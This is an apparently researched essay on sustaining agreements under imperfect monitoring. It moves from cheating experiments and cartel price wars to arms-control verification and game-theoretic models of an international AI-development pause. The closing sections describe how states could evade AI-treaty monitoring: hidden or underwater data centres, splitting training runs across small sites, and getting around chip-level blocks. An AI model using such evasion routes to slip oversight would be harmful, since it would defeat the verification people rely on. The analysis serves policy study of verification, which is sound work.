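Yet in the last three games, players cooperated 78% of the time with matching signals and 79% of the time without them. Players did understand the test, as Bao and colleagues estimate that 56% of those with matching signals used strategies based on mismatches, and most of these players never cooperated again after seeing one. Without matching signals, an estimated 76% of players always cooperated, regardless of the signals. Proof of cheating made players unforgiving, and because some people did cheat, this caused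 many breakdowns. Over the first five rounds, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points with matching signals and by 9 points without them.

This result may depend on the chat and on the discount factor, which was just too low to support cooperation without matching signals. Nearly every pair used the chat to coordinate, but they hardly ever discussed what to do if the signals differed. Bao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler in which chatting before the game led to a high rate of cooperation in the first round, which then declined steadily. When signals were noisy, cooperation was stable only if players could talk again before every round.

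The evidence on speed fits the theory better. In theory, both long delays and very frequent noisy news should undermine cooperation. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had pairs of players act as competing firms that saw only a noisy market price, and varied how long the players had to wait before changing their output. As players gained experience, collusion broke down when they could react very quickly or only slowly, but it survived at speeds in between.

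### Lies that nobody can trace

In these games, someone who cheats usually risks losing some cooperation. Other experiments remove that risk and test whether people will lie for money.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the result. A report of 1 to 5 earned that number of Swiss francs, and a report of 6 earned nothing. The experimenters could not tell whether any particular student had lied, but they knew that honest students would report each number about one time in six, or 16.7%. The 389 students who took part in the main version for the first time reported these results:

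| Payment claimed (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

If nobody lies in order to earn nothing, the students who claimed 0 were honest. A roll of 6 paid nothing and comes up one time in six, so multiplying the share of students who claimed 0 by six gives an estimate that up to 39% of all students were honest. By a similar calculation, at most 22% were willing to claim 5 francs whatever they had rolled. Many others seem to have lied only partly. Too many students claimed 4 francs for all of them to have rolled a 4, and a purely self-interested student would have claimed 5.

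A claim of 5 francs doesn't prove a lie, but it looks more suspicious than a claim of 1, so these lies were not strictly undetectable in the sense used here. In another version, students took their own coins from an envelope, sealed the rest in a second envelope and dropped it in a box, so nobody could learn what any of them had claimed. This made almost no difference, as 33% of these 137 students took all 5 francs, compared with 29% of a group whose envelopes the experimenters could trace. Tripling the payments didn't increase lying overall either.

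When 34 others could choose their payment without rolling a die, 85% chose 5 francs, so the students who rolled weren't just being modest in their claims. But honesty declined with practice. Among 111 students who took part twice, the share claiming 4 or 5 francs rose from 52% to 77%.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this general kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. They found that people lie surprisingly little, giving up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. They conclude that the main reasons are a wish to be honest and a wish to seem honest. The wish to seem honest should matter less when nobody can connect a claim to a person, but the Zurich envelope results suggest that a good deal of honesty remains even then.

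The assumption that people breach whenever they would gain from it is therefore wrong for many people, at least when the stakes are small. A dislike of lying works like the guilt in Robson's defence of Hobbes, and two people who dislike lying enough can keep an agreement even if nobody could ever detect a breach.

Relying on this honesty among strangers would still be risky. If 39% of people are fully honest, two strangers will both be honest only about 15% of the time, and ten strangers will almost never all be honest. The partial lies also suggest that parties to an unmonitored agreement may mostly keep it but cheat a little. In a newspaper experiment that Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi describe, more than 30% of customers put something in an unattended cash box, but on average people paid only a third of the price. Moreover, participants in the die-rolling experiments were asked individually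 to tell a researcher the truth, and none had an employer who wanted them to lie or feared that a rival was lying too.

### Secret price cuts and price wars

Members of a cartel have much more money at stake. Stigler argued in 1964 that their main problem is secret price cuts, such as a discount that one firm offers to a few large buyers. The more rivals a cheating firm has, the harder it is for any of them to notice the cut.

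Suppose each firm has 100 customers and normally loses 10 a year, give or take 3. If a cheating firm takes 8 extra customers from a single rival, that rival loses 18, which would rarely happen by chance. If it takes 2 extra customers from each of four rivals, each loses 12, which is within the normal range. The cheating firm gains the same amount in both cases, but in a larger cartel no single victim has strong evidence.

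In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model, as Aoyagi and Fréchette describe it, the firms share some evidence. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and all of them see the market price, which depends on total output and unpredictable demand. The firms restrict output as long as the price stays above an agreed level. If it falls below that level, then for a fixed number of periods they all produce as much as they would without an agreement, after which they restrict output again.

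In this equilibrium, no firm cheats. Price wars start only because demand is weak, and every firm knows this. The firms still go through with them, for the same reason that the villages had to act on false alarms. These price wars help sustain the cartel, though an outsider who sees prices collapse might conclude that it has failed.

When collusion falters depends on what firms know about demand. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, which designs a laboratory test of these ideas, compares Green and Porter's model with a 1986 model by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner. Green and Porter's model predicts price wars after unexpectedly weak demand. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms can predict demand and observe each other perfectly, so there are no false alarms to punish. But cheating becomes more profitable in a boom, so collusion should be harder to sustain when demand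 is strong.

### The railway cartel

Most of the statistical evidence comes from the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain east from Chicago in the 1880s. In a 1983 study, Porter estimated a model in which the railways switched at random between collusion and price wars, so he could identify the wars but not explain what set them off. In 1985 he studied what caused the wars and how long they lasted.

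Glenn Ellison returned to the same data in 1994 and tested Green and Porter's theory more directly. Aoyagi and Fréchette summarise the results, which support only part of the theory. Ellison found that between price wars the railways came much closer to behaving like a single monopoly than earlier estimates had indicated, which had suggested that they did not restrict competition very much. Several of the possible triggers he examined made a price war more likely, as the theory requires.

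But by Ellison's estimates, cheating did not raise the risk of a price war enough to make cheating unprofitable. Ellison also found signs that some railways had secretly cut their prices, which nobody does in Green and Porter's equilibrium. The railways' behaviour resembles that of the Tokyo students with poor signals, who responded to bad news but not strongly enough to deter cheating. The railways may also have had other ways to punish a cheat that don't show up in the data.

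### Sales reports and compensation

In the 1990s, the makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, and of vitamins used a less destructive method. Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz studied these cartels and a similar one in citric acid in papers published in 2007 and 2011. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, Harrington and Skrzypacz found that the members went to great lengths to share their sales figures, and that they sold to one another to move profits between firms.

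Suppose two firms agree to sell 500 tons each, at a profit of $1,000 a ton. At the end of the year, one reports sales of 540 tons and the other 460. As in the villages' compensation scheme, the firm that sold too much compensates the other, in this case by buying 40 tons from it at the cartel price. This transfers $40,000 of profit and restores the agreed split. The first firm therefore gains nothing if it won its extra customers with secret discounts, and the two firms avoid a price war if it was just lucky.

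However, a firm that oversells has a reason to lie about it. If it reports 500 tons instead of 540, it keeps the $40,000, and the other firm's poor sales look like weak demand. So the members need some independent check, such as trade statistics showing that buyers bought 1,000 tons in total. Aoyagi and colleagues cite a review of cartel studies in which Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found that industry associations and joint sales agencies helped cartels collect and share information.

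Harrington and Skrzypacz also built a model in which firms that can't see each other's prices need such transfers to sustain collusion. The players in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment cooperated a fair amount with private evidence and no transfers. But they played in pairs, and their signals were right 90% of the time. A cartel with several members and unpredictable demand has a harder problem, and its members would lose far more than the few dollars at stake in the experiment if they trusted the wrong partner.

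### The cartels nobody caught

Researchers know how the lysine and vitamin cartels worked mainly because the authorities caught them. The lysine case depended on an executive at one of the firms, Archer Daniels Midland, who secretly recorded meetings for the FBI. Firms that collude without meeting or keeping records give investigators much less to find, so these cases don't show that successful cartels need detailed reports and regular meetings.

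The record of known cartels could make sharing sales reports look almost essential, even if cartels that don't share them do just as well. Suppose there are 100 cartels, half of which share reports, and the authorities catch 30% of those that do and 5% of those that don't. They would catch 15 that share reports and two or three that don't. About 86% of the known cartels would then share reports, although only half of all cartels do.

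Data on discovered cartels could overstate or understate how long cartels last. They omit some cartels that collapse within weeks, before anyone investigates, which makes collusion look more stable than it is. They may also omit cartels that run for decades undiscovered, which would have the opposite effect. Prosecutors also rely heavily on members who confess, so they may find a disproportionate number of cartels whose members had already stopped trusting one another.

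The railway cartel largely avoids this problem. It operated before the United States banned such agreements in 1890, so it had little need to hide and nobody had to catch it. Its members could meet openly and publish their figures, which makes the signs that some still secretly cut prices more telling.

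## How have states policed agreements, and what would an AI pause need?

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the treaty and then expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other civilian products.

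In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States was suspicious but couldn't disprove the story, which some American scientists found plausible. Much stronger evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and two years later Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

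The Soviet breach may have been partly defensive. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991. Earlier visits might have reassured some Soviet officials, though a government that wanted the weapons anyway could have ignored what its inspectors found.

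Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet biological weapons programme, because equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets.

### A breach that anyone could measure

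The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. All production of CFC-11 was due to end by 2010, and countries had reported almost none since about 2006. Old foam still leaked the gas, but its concentration in the air should have fallen at a predictable rate.

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again. CFC-11 lasts for about 50 years and spreads around the world, so scientists could detect the breach without entering the country responsible.

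Global measurements couldn't identify that country precisely. In July 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam manufacturers in China had admitted using CFC-11. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. By then, the Chinese government had begun inspecting factories and prosecuting offenders. Annual global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the increase.

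About six years passed between the start of the increase in CFC emissions and the first report of it. This delay was tolerable because the extra gas did its damage slowly and gave no country a decisive advantage. Other countries also did not have to retaliate by making CFCs themselves. The offenders were companies, and their own government could punish them.

### Terms that make it pay to join

The Montreal Protocol also gave countries reasons to join. It restricted trade in CFCs and related products with countries that stayed out, and it set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that environmental treaties succeed when their terms make it worthwhile for countries to take part and comply.

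Suppose giving up CFCs would cost a country 1, and losing all its trade would cost it 2.5. If treaty members account for 20% of its trade, staying out costs it 0.5, so it stays out. At 60%, staying out costs 1.5, so it joins. The tipping point is 40%, where joining and staying out cost the same. As in Barrett and Dannenberg's coordination game, each country that joins gives the others more reason to join.

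These terms work because everyone can see whether a country has joined. They don't deter a factory in a member country from secretly using CFC-11, so the treaty also needed measurements of the air.

### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

Weapons rarely leave such a convenient trace, so states usually have to let others look inside their territory. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to agreement, because the openness that lets a rival confirm a state's compliance may also reveal how to attack it. An agreement is possible only if the state can be open enough to reassure the rival without endangering itself.

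The Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal, which would have let American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's territory and required both governments to exchange complete plans of their military establishments. *The politics of verification*, a 1980s chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes why the proposal was riskier for the Soviet Union. The United States already had enough weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate information about where those forces were. Open Skies could have reassured Americans who feared a surprise attack while also making it easier for the United States to launch one.

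A state can sometimes prove what its rival needs to know without revealing much else. The Carter administration planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters so an attacker wouldn't know where to aim. SIPRI describes how a state with such a system could open a random selection of shelters and let the other side's satellites count the missiles inside.

Suppose the state opens 460 shelters. If it has 200 missiles, the satellites should detect about 20, and the state can move those missiles afterwards. If it has secretly built another 200, the satellites should detect about 40. An alarm that goes off at 31 or more missiles would catch this breach about 95% of the time, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. But if the state has built only 20 extra missiles, the same alarm would catch it about 3% of the time.

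### How much cheating can a treaty afford to miss?

The shelter test is good enough only if 20 extra missiles don't matter. American governments in the 1970s called verification "adequate" if they could detect, in time to respond effectively, any cheating that posed a significant military risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) gives a similar standard, which also requires the United States to be able to offset the threat from a violation.

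Harold Brown, the defence secretary whose confidence scale O'Neill criticised, argued that this standard put the Soviet Union in a "double bind", because any cheating large enough to matter would be too large to hide. This is plausible for missiles when both sides already have thousands of warheads, but much less plausible for biological weapons, since a small factory can make enough to kill many people.

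A sound military argument can still be hard to defend in public. SIPRI describes a proposed ban on making nuclear explosive material, under which verification would count as adequate if it could detect secret production equal to 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. SIPRI estimated that production at that rate, 1% of the stockpile a year, could provide material for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown pointed out that a president who accepted this standard could expect to read about it on the front page of the *New York Times*.

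Critics also argued that small violations matter because a state that breaks minor rules may be testing whether anyone will respond, or showing that it can't be trusted. But inspectors who look for every minor breach will raise more false alarms. Some critics went further and wanted proof that no violation had escaped notice. One senator asked Brown how his wife would react if he told her that he was "adequately faithful", and Brown replied that it would "depend upon the alternative offered". No monitoring system can prove that every violation has been caught.

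The same chapter discusses whether a monitoring system should aim for a 90% chance of catching a secret nuclear test, to provide assurance, or about 30%, which might be enough to deter one.

Detecting a violation in time to respond is of little use if the response is slow or weak. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response* describes the treaty's inspections as the most intrusive of any nuclear arms agreement, but they ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019.

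Inspections under New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, ended more openly. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of past arms control, the United States kept to the treaty's limits anyway until it expired in February 2026. But Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, judges half a century of arms control verification successful, with a few notable exceptions.

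### How much detection would an AI pause need?

The same questions arise in proposals to pause advanced AI development. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, a leader and a follower, that agree to stop making their AI systems more capable while continuing safety research. If one secretly resumes, the other has a limited time, which Gan calls the response window, to find out and restart its own programme.

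In the main example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. About 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader, but as the gap closes, there is less to copy and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. If the leader can restart immediately, it therefore has a response window of 12 months.

Each country has these payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

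| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A side gets 3.2 for an advance that its rival doesn't answer in time. If the rival finds out within the window, it restarts, and both get 1.0, the payoff from an open race. The threat to restart is credible because the rival would get only 0.6 if it didn't.

Let P be the chance of detection within the window. A country that secretly advances gets 1.0 with probability P and 3.2 otherwise, so pausing is at least as good when

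2.5 ≥ P × 1.0 + (1 − P) × 3.2, or P ≥ 0.7/2.2 ≈ 32%.

In the model, successful cheating gives a country a payoff of 3.2, which is 0.7 more than it gets by complying. Being caught lowers that payoff by 2.2, so about a one-in-three chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. A country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. The agreement relies on deterrence, so it gives little protection against a government that underestimates its chance of being caught or values winning more than the model assumes.

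### Why the agreement runs out of time

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times a month that it would discover a secret programme. The chance of discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32%, the countries need

m ≥ 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, so discovery can take up to about 31 months on average. Monitoring can be this slow because the chance of early discovery deters cheating.

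Monitoring also costs each country 27 times m. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 and an open race 1.0, so neither country will pay more than 1.5. This limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Combining the two conditions gives the shortest window for which the agreement can work:

w ≥ 0.383/0.056 ≈ 6.9 months.

The window starts at 12 months but gets shorter because both countries double their computing power every six months during the pause. A follower that cheats later has the same gap to close but can do the research faster.

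| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed (m) | Cost to each country | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the pause is worth, and both countries would rather race. For comparison, Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause for five years.

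The cost limit also restricts how safe each country can feel. Even at the start, the most monitoring either will pay for gives only a 49% chance of discovery within the window. A 90% chance, which SIPRI associates with reassurance, would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

With only 32% detection, a country certain that its rival will comply does no better by complying than by cheating, and any doubt about the rival makes cheating the better choice. If the countries raise detection to 40%, complying is worthwhile for a country that is at least 57% sure of its rival. But by the same formulas, they could sustain that level only until about month ten. An agreement between countries that trust each other less would therefore end sooner.

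### Which of these numbers are assumptions?

The date of 18.9 months comes from an illustration. Gan chose the national payoffs and the monitoring cost without evidence to guide them. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes how fast computing power grows and sets the window for detecting a breach by the leader at 12 months throughout. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different dates:

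| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
| The leader's breaches also become faster as computing power grows | 12.4 |
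| Both countries do equal safety research, and monitoring confirms it | 25.5 |

(At half the cost, the limit comes from the planned length of the pause, which is 36 months. After month 31.8, the pause would end before a cheat could catch up.)

If a secret programme can move faster each year, monitoring that was good enough at the start will eventually be too slow. This conclusion is more robust than any of the dates. The countries could avoid the problem by also limiting the growth of computing power, which Gan's example leaves unrestricted.

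The example's result also depends heavily on treating the loss of the lead as decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats for all 36 months overtakes the paused leader but still loses the race, because the leader restarts with far more computing power and reaches the final milestone first. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

The payoffs also assume milder risks than the scenario the rest of the model uses. In that scenario, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader facing those odds would rather fall behind than restart, so the follower has no reason to fear being caught. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

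The model leaves out false alarms, and it counts only the resources used for monitoring, not the security risks that concern Coe and Vaynman. Racing remains an equilibrium even when a pause is possible, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race between two firms.

### Building the rules into the chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a technology that might make monitoring quicker. A secure processor attached to each AI chip would report what the chip had been doing, or block anything the agreement forbade. A tamper-resistant case would protect the processor.

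Their test for a stable agreement uses three quantities. U is the value of winning an AI race, where continued cooperation is worth 1. c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe. v is the chance that the first state to cheat would win if there were no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither state gains by cheating when

U × (1 − c) × v < 1.

Faster detection lowers v. If the other state notices the cheating at once, two equal states have about even chances, so v is about 50%. If the cheating state builds a long lead first, v could be much higher.

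| Value of winning (U) | Chance of catastrophe (c) | The agreement is stable if v is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Aarne and Petrie consider the second row reasonable and think their chips could detect cheating fast enough to keep v below 74%. In the last row, even instant detection isn't enough, because a state with a 50% chance of winning would still gain by cheating. The result therefore depends heavily on U. They estimate that U would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. They choose 1.5 because they expect states to care much less about further gains than about keeping what they have. That may be true of many governments, but a rival would find it hard to verify.

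If catastrophe is likely enough, a state gains nothing by cheating, even if it is sure to win the race. The paper gives the threshold probability as 1/U, but the inequality implies 1 − 1/U, or 33% when U is 1.5.

Both this test and Gan's allow a cheat good odds of success, 68% in one example and up to 74% in the other. But Aarne and Petrie don't include the cost of monitoring or the growth of computing power, so their agreement has no expiry date. They also count defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic and that a more accurate value would make racing somewhat more attractive.

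They compare two ways of using the chips. If the chips only report violations, a state that discovers cheating can respond at once with all its computing power. The resulting race could be sudden and dangerous, because both states would have large numbers of unrestricted chips. If the chips block forbidden work, cheating is much harder, but a state that finds a way around the block gains a bigger advantage because its rivals' chips are still restricted. A more effective block can therefore make getting around it more tempting.

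A state that is already ahead may also refuse to join. With U at 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would prefer to race unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 17%. The other state could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader.

### What could inspectors find?

An AI pause would be easiest to verify if cheating required huge numbers of specialised chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Inspectors could start by visiting declared sites, counting chips and installing cameras. Most of the other methods it reviews need years of research first.

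Tracking advanced chips is more practical because their supply chain relies heavily on two companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and ASML makes all the machines that print their finest features. Members of an agreement could also refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members.

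Tracking new chips doesn't account for those already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world's advanced AI chips are equivalent to 20.2 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI traced the equivalent of 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

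Whether anyone could find a hidden data centre depends on its size:

| Size in H100 chips | What an observer might notice |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts of power and cooling towers that are unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test of satellite images, a program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most sites of 10,000 chips if nobody tries to hide them. If a state does try, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They stress that evidence on concealment is thin and that intelligence agencies may do better. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could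 hide chips under the sea, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them.

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would exceed the strictest limit in three days but need about eight years to exceed the loosest. A hidden site of 100,000 chips would exceed the loosest limit in under ten months, within the 12-month response window at the start of Gan's pause.

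Brown's double bind may apply to AI only for a while. Cheating now requires a large facility, but better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Scher and Thiergart add that a state could spread one training run over many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. Eventually, a dangerous project might be small enough to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore lists 28 ways to verify limits on the research itself, not just on computing power, including methods for finding covert projects.

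For known data centres, inspectors have to check what the chips are doing without stealing the models or code. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent methods:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
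- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Some of these methods could ease the conflict between openness and security. For example, inspectors could rerun part of a declared training run on a small cluster of computers that both sides trust, so that neither has to hand over its secrets. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. The methods that rely on people are closer to ready, though how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. The Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet about 15 years passed before Pasechnik defected.

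Researchers have paid less attention to what governments should do after they find a violation. Scher and Thiergart do not cover enforcement, and Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection. In Gan's example, if a country needs time to restart its programme, each of the first two months it needs shortens the life of the agreement by about four months.
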